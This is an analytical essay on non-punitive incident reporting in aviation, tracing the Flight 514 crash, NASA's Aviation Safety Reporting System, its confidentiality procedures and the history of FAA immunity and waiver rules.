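# Non-punitive incident reporting and just culture: how organisations learn from failures that people could hide

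## Why people hide failures and what a reporting system must change

Non-punitive incident reporting means collecting accounts of errors, hazards and narrow escapes from the people involved, on the promise that, within stated limits, they will not be punished for what they report. Just culture is the doctrine that usually sets those limits. Under it, an organisation leaves honest error unpunished but still acts against reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. Aviation has run the best-known scheme since 1976, and railways, hospitals and fire services have since built their own. All of these schemes have to deal with the fact that the person who made a mistake is often the first to know of it, sometimes the only one, and may have good reason to keep quiet. Companies that develop AI face the same problem, since their staff may see a system go wrong long before anyone outside does.

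### The warning before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport near Washington when it hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles short of the airport, killing all 92 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) traces the crash to a misunderstanding over a standard phrase. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were still 44 miles out at 7,000 feet. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, the altitude that the side view on his chart gave for a point six miles from the airport. The side view showed nothing further out, but the overhead view on the same chart gave 3,400 feet as the minimum for the published route over the hills. The captain noticed that figure on the way down, discussed it with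 his crew and decided that it did not apply to them. The controller expected the crew to follow the chart and keep themselves clear of the ground.

Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake at the same place. They too descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed normally, and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late correction. This crew avoided harm by luck, since nobody corrected the mistake during the flight.

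The airline was United, according to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an issue of CALLBACK, the newsletter of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In January 1974 United had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems without naming themselves or their fellow crew members, and had promised not to punish anyone over what it learned. The captain reported the event. United investigated and sent its own pilots a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but TWA's pilots received no such notice.

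CALLBACK's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) draws the usual lesson, that no system existed to pass what United's pilots knew to pilots at other airlines. This is correct but incomplete. According to the NTSB, United did contact Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff in the Dulles tower, and its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when they had time. United also tested the chart on several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and the company concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA.

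In *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the pilots' association AOPA, Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, says more bluntly that United told the FAA about the confusing language and the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information. Her recollection is second-hand and four decades old, but it fits the Board's finding that the US Air Force and TWA itself had already warned the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. The FAA had therefore been told of the general danger, but the story of how this chart led a qualified crew into the hills at this airport had not spread. That story would probably have helped the next captain more than a complaint about terminology.

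Nobody knows how many other crews had such stories. Witnesses told the Board that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked for a system that gave immunity to the person reporting. ASRS, which the FAA pays for and NASA runs, grew out of that request.

### What only the people involved know

The October flight looked like an ordinary landing to outsiders, so no inspector had reason to examine it. If someone had checked the flight data recorder, it would have shown that the aircraft descended to 1,800 feet too early, but not that the captain believed he was allowed to be at that altitude or that he had looked at one half of the chart and overlooked the other. The cockpit voice recorder on Flight 514 did capture the reasoning that led the crew into the error, but investigators listened to it only because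 the aircraft had crashed.

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, gives three reasons why accident investigators are better at establishing what happened than why it happened. Accidents are rare, so there are few cases to learn from. Pilots are usually in the crash themselves and often unable to explain it afterwards. And a surviving pilot who admits an error faces serious legal and financial consequences. Near misses are far more common, the witnesses survive, and there is usually no damage for anyone to sue over.

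His third contrast is slightly overstated. A near miss may not lead to a lawsuit, but a regulator can still suspend a person's licence and an employer can still dismiss them. Reynard blames the poor yield of earlier aviation schemes, which go back to the early 1940s, mainly on people's reluctance to describe their own errors to an authority with power over them. When they are protected, people do describe their errors. By his count, reporters admitted human error in more than 70 percent of the approximately 297,000 reports ASRS received in its first nineteen years, though this figure excludes people who never reported.

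### Kinds of reporting

A confidential report has an author whom the recipient knows but does not name to others, while an anonymous report has no known author. Anonymity protects reporters better because the recipient has no name to leak. But the recipient also cannot ask the reporter to clarify an unclear account, which *National Confidential Reporting Schemes*, an aviation safety guide, counts as the main drawback of anonymity. If United's captain had left his name off and forgotten to mention which view of the chart he had relied on, the company might never have found the trap. ASRS gets some of both benefits because its analysts can telephone the reporter before they remove the name.

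Reports may also be voluntary or mandatory, and European aviation law uses both. SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* explains that the mandatory part covers occurrences that endanger an aircraft or the people in it, or would do so if not corrected, and the voluntary part covers other safety information. According to a European Parliament summary, people must file a mandatory report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event. Reynard, who ran a voluntary system and was likely to favour it, thought that compulsion yields more reports but less detailed ones, because people fill in the boxes and worry about where the form will go. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for confidential reporting, concedes that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may have grown, or people may have become more willing to report it.

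Mandatory reporting does not have to be punitive. The European Union (2014) states in its regulation that the sole purpose of occurrence reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to attribute blame or liability. But a legal duty to report does not eliminate the problem of silence. The October crew could have ignored such a duty about as safely as an invitation to report, because nobody else knew there was anything to report.

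Accident investigation begins after harm has occurred. Officials with legal powers work back from wreckage, recordings and testimony to a published probable cause. An incident report starts with someone's own account, and there is usually no wreckage to examine. The two complement each other, and ASRS keeps them separate by excluding accidents from its protections.

Whistleblowing is also different, because a whistleblower discloses an organisation's wrongdoing, usually against its wishes. United's captain told his employer about his own mistake because it had asked for such reports. The two overlap when an employee reports a hazard that management knew about and did not fix. The report may describe the same defect as an ordinary incident report, but the employer now has something to hide as well, so its promise not to punish is much less reliable.

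### A model of the decision to report

A little arithmetic shows how these protections are supposed to work. The model below is an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose a pilot has made a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it brings a benefit *b*, as the pilot sees it, such as the satisfaction of getting a bad chart fixed. It costs some effort, *c*. If the authorities punish the mistake, the sanction costs the pilot *S*. The chance of that sanction is *p* if the pilot reports and *q* if the pilot stays silent, because the mistake may come to light anyway. Reporting is then worth *b* − *c* − *pS*, and silence is worth −*qS*. The pilot reports when the first is larger, which comes to

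*b* − *c* > (*p* − *q*)*S*.

Only the extra risk that the report creates, the difference between *p* and *q*, matters. Suppose *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *S* = 100 and *q* = 0.05.

| Arrangement | *p* | Extra risk cost, (*p* − *q*)*S* | Net gain from reporting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.30 | 25 | −24 | Silence |
| Confidentiality | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | Report |
| Full waiver of sanction | 0 | −5 | 6 | Report |

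If confidentiality holds, it lowers *p* to *q*, because the report adds nothing to the chance that someone finds out by another route. A waiver of sanction is a promise not to penalise a person who reported, even when other evidence proves the violation. A full waiver lowers *p* to zero, so reporting is worth a further 5 to the pilot, who no longer has to fear discovery.

With these numbers, the pilot reports only if doing so adds less than one percentage point to the risk of sanction. A pilot who suspects that a "confidential" form adds two points stays silent, whether or not the suspicion is fair. Halving the sanction does not help the unprotected pilot either, because the expected loss from the extra risk is still 12.5, against a benefit of 1. It therefore matters a great deal who receives the report. In 1975 the FAA first tried to collect reports itself, promising not to use them against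 the people who filed them. It handed the job to NASA because people distrusted that promise.

People also have the most to gain from staying silent about near misses. Hiding a crash gains them little because *q* is close to 1, but after a near miss *q* may be close to zero, so nearly all of *p* counts against reporting. Closer monitoring would raise *q* and narrow the gap between *p* and *q*, though only for errors that leave a trace. A waiver is worth *qS* more than confidentiality alone, so it adds no incentive to report when nobody could otherwise have found out and *q* is zero.

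Protecting reporters does not raise *b*. Connell told AOPA that about 42 percent of ASRS reports involve no infraction. Those reporters have little to fear from the regulator and no immunity to gain, so they must think the report is worth the trouble. Reynard expected most people to stop writing if they saw no results. In the model, *b* would then have fallen below *c*, and even perfect confidentiality would bring in no reports.

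The model leaves out several motives. Shame can keep a person silent even when there is no sanction. Loyalty to colleagues can too, because one pilot's confession is often evidence against the other pilot in the cockpit. This is presumably why United let its pilots leave out the names of their fellow crew members as well as their own. Professional duty, on the other hand, leads some people to report even when the inequality predicts that they will stay silent. The October report therefore does not prove that United's promise worked, since the captain might have spoken up without it.

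### The case for sanctions

A serious objection to non-punitive reporting is that sanctions give people a reason to take care, so removing them may encourage carelessness. Someone could cut a corner and then file a report to avoid punishment. The usual answer is to exclude deliberate violations and crimes from protection, and just culture is the approach used to decide where that line falls.

For honest mistakes, the model gives a rough estimate of how much deterrence is lost. Without protection, the pilot keeps quiet and faces an expected penalty of *qS*, which is 5, rather than the threatened 30. Confidentiality leaves that expected penalty in place. A full waiver removes it, which encourages the pilot to report but also reduces deterrence by 5. The loss is larger where discovery is likely anyway. The objection is therefore stronger against waivers than against confidentiality.

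A profession that penalises its members for not asking when in doubt may well get more of them to ask, because care is partly a habit, and institutions can train and enforce habits. A fine might not have made the captain of Flight 514 more careful, since his own life already depended on the altitude. About half an hour before the crash, another pilot who was given a similar clearance far from the airport asked the controller for the minimum altitude, accepted a radar-guided approach and landed safely. The NTSB cited this as the reaction to expect of a pilot in doubt.

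The FAA narrowed its waiver in 1979, after controversy over whether reporters should have one at all. Reynard judged that keeping the broader version, at a time when effective enforcement was also demanded, would eventually have ended both the waiver and ASRS itself.

The case for accountability does not depend on whether punishment deters anyone. People who lose relatives want to know who decided what, and the public trusts pilots and controllers with lives on the understanding that they will answer for what they do. The Board welcomed programmes like United's but still wrote that final and absolute responsibility for a flight rests with the captain. It also listed among the contributing factors the FAA's failure to act on a problem the agency had known about for several years. A report with every name removed cannot be used to hold anyone to account. Confidentiality may also protect institutions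 as well as individuals. NASA warns that a company running its own closed scheme may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad.

Defenders of protected reporting can reply that the claim is weakest for near misses, where protection is mostly used, because nobody has died or been bereaved. That reply is fair but incomplete, because the passengers on the October flight came very close to hitting a hillside, and a confidential scheme does not require anyone to explain to them what happened.

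## How NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report

### The FAA's own programme

The FAA opened its own reporting programme on 30 April 1975, five months after the crash of Flight 514. In the circular setting out the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency promised to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The exceptions were accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

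The problem was that a pilot posted the form to a study group inside the FAA, the agency that could suspend his licence. He could tick a box beside the space for his name to request anonymity "to the extent permitted by law", but he had to identify himself to the FAA to make the request. The waiver did not apply if his mistake looked reckless, and the people deciding whether it was reckless would have his own account of it. The 1975 terms did not prohibit them from using that account.

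Pilots also remembered an earlier scheme, in which the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft from 1968 to 1971. The FAA had promised immunity but withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports then fell so far that it abandoned the scheme as useless. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law-journal history that draws heavily on congressional testimony, adds that many people in aviation believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted data they gave it. Most aviation organisations opposed the 1975 programme. Linda Connell, the former ASRS director, said in her AOPA interview that the Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself.

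Accounts differ on whether the FAA's programme received no reports or very few. Connell told AOPA that it received none in its first six months. General Aviation News (2012) also says that "not one report was submitted", but that article relies on Connell too, so it is not independent evidence. John Leyden, president of the controllers' union, testified in 1979, while arguing for keeping ASRS as it was, that the volume of reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over. NASA received 1,464 reports in its first three months, so a tenfold rise would mean the FAA had been receiving roughly 50 a month. Perhaps a few reports began to arrive after the first six months, or perhaps one of the two figures is imprecise.

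Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, date NASA's proposal for the system to June 1975 and its agreement with the FAA to 15 August. The FAA had therefore agreed to stop collecting reports itself less than four months after it started. This doesn't quite fit the usual account, in which the FAA waited for reports, got none and turned to NASA. Opposition from aviation organisations probably did more to bring about the handover than a lack of reports did, and some pilots may have been waiting for NASA to take over.

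NASA began receiving reports on 15 April 1976, under new rules set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976). NASA would return the part of the form that carried the reporter's name, keep no copy, and normally delete identifying details within 24 to 48 hours. The FAA could no longer use a report as disciplinary evidence, even where the conduct was reckless, but it could still act on what it learned elsewhere. The aviation organisations had agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after the FAA made minor changes that kept airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. Their representatives sat on the scheme's advisory committee and, according to NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, became strong advocates for it.

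Because these changes came at once, nobody can work out how much of the rise in reports was due to NASA and how much to the new protections or the unions' support. The waiver is a less likely explanation, because the FAA had offered one from the start. Who received the reports did matter, since the pilots' union had made a recipient other than the FAA a condition of any scheme.

### One report, step by step

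Suppose an airline captain taxis past a worn stop line at night, brakes, and finds that no other aircraft is near. Nobody has noticed, but she decides to tell NASA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), Advisory Circular 00-46F, sets out the current rules. She fills in Form 277B, on paper or online. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions. An identification strip on the form carries her name and contact details, and the rest is her account of the event. The 1976 version had questions about what had happened, why the reporter thought it had happened, and how to prevent it from happening again.

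NASA stamps the report with the date and time. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the system up to the end of 2023, two analysts then read it within five working days. They look first for crimes and accidents, because confidentiality covers neither. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, both with the reporter's name attached. In the system's first three months, NASA passed on 12 accident reports. It also sent one report to its lawyers as a possible crime, and they decided it was not one.

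These crimes include hijacking, smuggling and sabotage. Eisenbraun notes that NASA does not screen reports for breaches of the flying regulations, so it does not pass on the captain's name because of her mistake. If the analysts think the worn line is an urgent hazard, they remove the details that identify her and alert the FAA or the airport.

The analysts give every report a broad classification and combine reports of the same event into one record. They choose only some for detailed analysis. If the captain's account leaves something unclear, an analyst can telephone her and ask, for instance, whether she had the airport chart open or whether the lights beside the line were working. In 1979 about 16 percent of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters.

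When the analysis is finished, NASA sends the stamped strip back to the captain as proof that she filed a report. She may need it to claim the waiver of sanction. The analysts also de-identify the text by removing everything that could reveal the people or organisations in it. They often replace airport names with "ZZZ". NASA then destroys the original report, both on paper and in electronic form.

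### Why NASA keeps no copy of the strip

Once NASA returns the strip, it no longer has the reporter's name, so it cannot leak the name or give it to a court or a future FAA administrator. The report, confidential until then, becomes anonymous for practical purposes. Pilots therefore have to trust NASA only while it holds their names. If NASA kept a list of names, they would have to trust everyone who later had charge of it, and they had already seen the FAA withdraw one promise.

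In the first system, NASA kept a log to make sure that it returned every strip. The log held only the strips' serial numbers and dates, and the serial numbers had no connection with NASA's report numbers, so nobody could use the log to match a person to a report.

How long NASA keeps names is less clear than it used to be. The 1976 circular gave 24 to 48 hours as the normal time for removing identities, and by 1979 NASA's goal was 72 hours. The 2021 circular specifies only that identities be removed "within a timely manner".

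This arrangement has drawbacks. If a similar event a year later raises a new question, NASA cannot call the captain again. If she loses the strip, she cannot prove that she filed a report. Until 1979, NASA kept a record of dates and places, without names, for 45 days so that it could tell the FAA whether anyone had reported a particular incident. Since then, reporters have had to prove the filing themselves.

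About 99 percent of the first quarter's reporters gave their names. Billings and colleagues took this as a sign that people were not worried about exposure. It is decent evidence of trust, but anyone who wanted proof of filing had to supply an address so that NASA could return the strip.

### Who reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By April 2026, according to CALLBACK, it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had received more than 2.3 million in total. The same issue gives a breakdown for February 2026, when somewhat fewer reports came in.

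| Reporters, February 2026 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53.1% |
| General aviation pilots | 1,418 | 16.0% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 14.7% |
| Military and other | 672 | 7.6% |
| Controllers | 266 | 3.0% |
| Mechanics | 260 | 2.9% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 2.6% |
| Total | 8,846 | |

These figures can include copies of reports that airlines and other organisations forward from their own internal programmes, and two pilots on the same flight may each file a report. The totals therefore don't measure the number of separate decisions to write to NASA, and some of the growth since 1976 reflects better links between reporting systems.

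Controllers once supplied a far larger share of the reports. They wrote 34 percent of a sample from the first quarter, and 44.5 percent of the roughly 14,000 reports NASA had received when an analysis appeared in 1979. Their share has probably dropped to 3 percent because they now have their own scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP). The waiver in the 2021 circular does not apply to controllers covered by ATSAP, so they have less to gain from writing to NASA directly.

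ATSAP cannot be the main reason that so few reports come from controllers, because their share was already about as low before the program began as it is now. NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996), an issue of CALLBACK, lists 83 reports from controllers among the 2,568 that arrived in March 1996, or 3.2 percent.

Controllers' share of reports fell mostly because other groups sent more. In the late 1970s, when ASRS received about 5,500 reports a year, controllers sent roughly 200 a month. The same number in March 1996 would have been only about 8 percent of the intake. Controllers actually sent fewer than half as many, which accounts for the rest of the drop. Their number has since recovered to 266, though ATSAP may explain part of the recovery, because slides from NASA (2021) show ATSAP reports going into ASRS.

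A rule change in 1979 may be one reason pilots' reports increased. Before then, one person's report protected everyone involved in an incident, so a controller who filed also protected the pilots. Afterwards, only the person who filed was protected. Eisenbraun expected this to produce more reports about each incident.

### What the reports can and cannot establish

NASA does not verify or validate reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and nobody else can easily do so once NASA has returned the identifying strip to the reporter. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in 1979, complained that much of the ASRS data was nearly a year old and unverified, whereas the FAA knew the sources of its own data.

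Replies to 108 of NASA's alerts from the first quarter provide a rough check on accuracy. In 12 cases the reply was that the information was insufficient, or apparently incorrect or incomplete, and in another 15 that a study had found no problem with the system. The other three-quarters of the replies raised neither objection. But analysts had picked the reports behind these alerts because they seemed credible and important, and in many cases the FAA was judging its own procedures, so the replies are little evidence of how accurate an ordinary report is.

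In its slides, NASA (2017) describes ASRS as a system for generating hypotheses, sometimes from weak signals. That is a sensible way to use it, since the captain's report gives good reason to inspect the stop line but is a poor basis for estimating how often pilots cross such lines.

The reporters also select themselves. In 1979 most reports from general aviation came from professional pilots flying sophisticated aircraft on instruments, and far fewer came from private pilots flying by sight. An evaluation that year found that few people other than professional pilots and controllers knew enough about the system. The number of reports also rises and falls with the amount of flying, so a drop does not necessarily mean that safety has improved. Reports fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

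Connell told AOPA in 2018 that expert reviewers chose which reports entered the public database, and that only about 7 percent did. A count of fatigue reports there therefore includes only cases that somebody chose to report and a reviewer then selected.

### Has confidentiality ever failed?

The FAA states in its 2021 circular that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. It made the same claim in 1979, when the system had received just over 17,000 reports, and Connell repeated it to AOPA after the total passed one million.

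All of these assurances come from the agencies that run or pay for the scheme, and the agencies cite no outside audit. There is still some reason to believe them, because a pilot whom the FAA had punished over a leaked report would have had strong incentives to say so, and pilots' organisations would have had strong incentives to publicise it. It would be much harder to detect a leak to an employer who never admitted knowing who had written the report.

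The claim also excludes the accident and crime reports that the rules require NASA to pass on with names attached. Connell's version was that ASRS itself had never breached a reporter's confidentiality, which does not rule out a colleague recognising an unusual event from the published account.

### Who pays

The FAA pays for the reporting system, even though pilots would not trust the FAA with their reports. According to the 2017 slides, the FAA reimburses NASA under an agreement between the two agencies, but NASA itself pays for the director, to protect the system's independence.

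This keeps names from the FAA, but it does not protect the ASRS budget. In 1979 Bond argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified, and Eisenbraun reports that Bond did not think it would matter much if his proposed changes ended the system. An aviation magazine claimed at the time that the FAA was also angry about an ASRS study that contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions. Congress and the aviation organisations pushed back and ASRS survived, though a less popular scheme might not have.

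Concern about cuts arose again in June 2025, when the government asked for public comments on the system. Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes an AOPA director who had been told that the request was part of a routine review. Federal law generally requires such a review at least every three years for programmes that collect data. ASRS was still operating when it marked its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026.

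Funding that doesn't keep up with the workload may be a bigger danger to the system than abolition. Connell said in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the system received about 32,000 reports a year at that time. In 2017 it received 94,302, and the contractor had a staff of 28, some of them part-time. If two people read every report, each staff member has to read an average of about 26 each working day, in addition to telephoning reporters and analysing cases in detail.

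## Immunity: what a reporter is spared, and on what conditions

### Two separate protections

Pilots often use "immunity" for two separate protections that they can get by reporting to NASA, and a pilot can have one without the other. A use restriction limits the evidence that the FAA can bring against a reporter, and a waiver of sanction limits the penalty that it can impose once it has proved a violation.

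The use restriction in section 91.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.25) prohibits the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from one, to enforce the general flying rules, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. In its 2021 circular, the FAA makes the same promise for every kind of enforcement action. The reporter has no deadline, and even a deliberate violation qualifies if it was not a crime.

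The waiver matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA treats a report to NASA as a sign of a constructive attitude, and it will not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
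- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA may still formally find that the person committed a violation. That finding brings no fine or suspension, but it counts as a prior violation if the same person needs a waiver again within five years. Pilots can therefore send NASA as many reports as they like, but they cannot keep relying on the waiver. The circular also does not rule out revoking a certificate, a harsher penalty than suspending it.

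The FAA could withdraw the waiver more easily than the use restriction, because dropping the restriction would require changing a regulation. The waiver is a policy in an advisory circular, and the FAA states that the circular's contents do not have the force of law.

### An altitude deviation seen on radar

Suppose a controller clears an airline captain to climb to 11,000 feet and she sets 12,000 by mistake. The controller sees on radar that the aircraft has passed 11,000 and tells her to descend. No other aircraft is near, but an FAA inspector obtains the radar data and the recording of the clearance.

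If the captain sends no report, the inspector can use this evidence to prove a violation. The FAA then decides on a penalty, considering factors such as her experience, her attitude and the danger to others.

If she writes to NASA on the sixth day, the FAA cannot use her account, but it can still use the radar data, because that did not come from her, and it can find that she committed a violation. If it does, she produces the stamped strip that NASA returned to her, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension. If she writes on the twelfth day, her account is still protected, but she has lost the waiver. She can't argue that she learned of the mistake late, because the controller told her about it at the time.

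| What happened | Can the FAA use her report? | Can it find a violation? | Can it fine or suspend her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen on radar, no report | No report exists | Yes | Yes |
| Seen on radar, report on day 6 | No | Yes | No |
| Seen on radar, report on day 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seen on radar, deliberate, report on day 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody else noticed, report on any day | No | No, for lack of evidence | No |

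The table applies only if the captain has no recent violation on her record and the deviation was not a crime. It also covers only her. If the first officer shares responsibility for the wrong setting and does not file his own report, the FAA can suspend him over the same event.

The waiver adds nothing in the bottom row, as the earlier model of the decision to report predicts. It is valuable when somebody else has seen the mistake. In those cases the FAA may already know what happened, but it usually lacks the pilot's explanation, which the waiver encourages her to give to NASA.

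### The 1956 rule

American regulators tried these protections separately before combining them. By the mid-1950s, near-collisions between aircraft were becoming more frequent. Some airlines had set up anonymous reporting schemes, but these failed because pilots feared federal discipline, according to an official chronology quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2008). In February 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, promised to keep reporters' identities confidential and not to use their reports in disciplinary proceedings.

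This protection, which the chronology calls immunity, only restricted how the regulator could use a report. The FAA's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959) explains that the regulator could still punish a reporter if it had evidence from elsewhere.

The rule lasted until July 1959. The Board said it ended the rule because three years of reports had made the circumstances of near-collisions fairly predictable, so further reports would only repeat what it knew. If that is true, a use restriction without a waiver had brought in a useful number of reports. The explanation may also have been a polite way to close a scheme that the newly created FAA did not want. The FAA had just set up its own programme, in which field staff investigated each near-collision and could recommend enforcement action. From then on, a pilot who reported a near-collision gave the FAA evidence it might use against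 him.

### Immunity for near-collisions, 1968 to 1971

The FAA later acknowledged in its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) that many incidents might be going unreported because the people involved feared enforcement, and that the reports it did get were not always informative. Time's *The Crowded Skies*, which discusses figures for 1966, includes a union claim that controllers between Boston and Washington reported five to nine losses of separation a week when the true number was 20 to 25. Some controllers kept quiet to avoid getting themselves or flight crews into trouble. The FAA called the union's charges exaggerated.

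From 1 January 1968 the FAA made a much broader promise than the 1956 one. If anyone reported a near-collision, the agency would take no action against any pilot, controller or other person involved, even if its own investigation found a violation. The policy made no exception for recklessness. But reporters sent the form to the FAA, which asked for their name, address and signature and would keep these from the public on written request. Reporters therefore had a full waiver but no confidentiality from the regulator, roughly the reverse of the 1956 arrangement.

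The FAA's circulars show that this immunity lasted four years. The FAA first offered it for a one-year study. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) extended it through 1969, and the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it to the end of 1971. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) confirms that it ended on 31 December 1971. Eisenbraun cites 1979 testimony that the FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year and that reports then collapsed. The mistake about the date may have come from the one-year term of the original offer. If reports collapsed because the immunity had gone, they must have done so after 31 December 1971.

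They may have, but the surviving numbers are poor evidence for it. *A Statistical Evaluation of Aircraft Collision-Hazard Warning System Techniques* (1970) gives an estimate of more than 2,000 reported near-collisions a year in the United States. The nearest later figures are 568 pilot reports in 1980 and 758 in 1985, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012). Reports appear to have fallen by around 70 percent between 1970 and 1980, but by 1980 pilots could write to NASA instead, and the 1970 estimate may not have counted the same things.

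The FAA's count was also unreliable. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, explains that until 1985 the agency entered a report in its database only after an inspector had investigated it. Some reports were never investigated, and others never reached headquarters. The omissions came to light because the FAA had been citing a falling number of near-collisions as evidence that flying was still safe after it dismissed most of its controllers in 1981. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many were missing from the database. The FAA then raised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. The number for 1980 may be too low for the same reason.

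An earlier survey also makes it hard to attribute all the reports received around 1970 to the waiver. In 1961 the FAA paid the Flight Safety Foundation, a private body, to collect accounts of near-collisions for a year while protecting reporters' identities. The Foundation analysed more than 2,500 incidents. The comparison is rough, because asking people for reports brings in more than leaving them to file a form on their own. Even so, a private body that protected names seems to have done about as well as a regulator that offered a full waiver.

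### The generous terms of 1976

When NASA took over the reports in 1976, pilots had both protections for the first time. One report still protected everyone involved in the event, with the same exceptions as in the FAA's own programme. The full report had to arrive within five days, or within 15 if a written notice arrived within five.

The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported a particular event. If someone had, the inspector closed the case. The waiver also applied if the FAA missed the deadline. A pilot who had never heard of the scheme could therefore avoid a suspension because a controller had reported the event or because an inspector had asked too late.

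### Bond's attempt to end the waiver

In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the FAA Administrator, announced that he would end the waiver and keep the use restriction. He argued that NASA had shown it could keep names secret, so reporters no longer needed the waiver's protection. The FAA would never see their reports, but it could punish violations it learned about in other ways. This was close to the 1956 rule, except that NASA received the reports.

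Bond's plan would not have allowed the FAA to build a case on the information in a report, but many of his opponents thought it would. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that nobody would provide detailed information and then let the FAA build a case on it. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the scheme, made a better argument. He asked whether Bond could assume that the average user, already suspicious of the FAA, would understand the distinction and keep reporting. Pilots who believed that their reports could hurt them might stop filing them, whatever the rule said.

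Bond said that the waiver had seriously damaged enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the waiver had blocked another 116. If those 116 would otherwise have gone ahead, the FAA lost about 26 percent of its cases. Enforcement actions against airlines and their staff had also fallen by 22 percent while traffic grew.

Burton replied that the waiver was responsible for only some of the damage. In about 28 percent of the halted cases, the FAA had failed to query NASA's records within 45 days, or had been unable to. In another 40 percent, its own inspectors had described deficiencies in FAA equipment or procedures. If these percentages apply to the 116 cases, the two groups contain about 32 and 46 of them, which leaves about 37. But the second group only partly supports Burton's argument, because a confusing procedure may explain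 why a pilot broke a rule without excusing him completely.

A figure from ASRS managers made the problem look even smaller. They examined a sample of the queries that the FAA had sent NASA in 1978 and found that only 175 of about 3,300, or 5.3 percent, matched a report. In 21 of these 175 cases, the waiver did not apply, because the case involved a deliberate act or something else outside its terms. The FAA still took no action, apparently because its staff did not know the rules.

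The 26 percent and 5.3 percent figures can both be right because they measure different things. Bond counted cases against airline pilots that the FAA said it would have pursued, and airline pilots were among those most likely to know about ASRS. The managers counted every query in their sample, whether or not it would have led to a penalty. The waiver could therefore have blocked a large share of the cases against airline pilots while affecting very little of the FAA's enforcement overall.

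In the same study, NASA was receiving about 5,500 reports a year, of which only about 3 percent dealt with enforcement matters. Eisenbraun concludes that the other 97 percent did not involve violations, but that does not follow. The 3 percent appears to be the 175 matches divided by 5,500, so it measures how often the FAA asked about an event that somebody had also reported. The other 97 percent would include any report of a violation that the FAA never noticed.

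Bond's example of abuse was an airline that had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. This does show people using the scheme as insurance, and in 1977 a lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association had openly recommended filing as a way to take the punishment out of an FAA overreaction. But a safety researcher would want reports of near-violations, and a pilot who files for selfish reasons may still give useful information about a hazard. Bond's example would be a better argument against the waiver if it had shown that the pilots' reports were empty or misleading.

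The aviation organisations also made some weak arguments. They said that none of the known abuses had involved an accident, an injury or a death, but this was to be expected because the waiver did not cover accidents. John Winant, who chaired the scheme's advisory subcommittee, said that the scheme had received 16,000 reports in under three years, largely because of the waiver, and that more than 11,000 involved human error. But a waiver alone had brought the FAA's own programme very few reports. Even so, pilots might have objected to losing the waiver.

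Bond also argued that third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, so the scheme would survive without the waiver. He may have been right about the number of reports, but the other four in ten presumably came from people describing their own mistakes, and those are the reports that can explain why somebody misread a chart or misheard a clearance.

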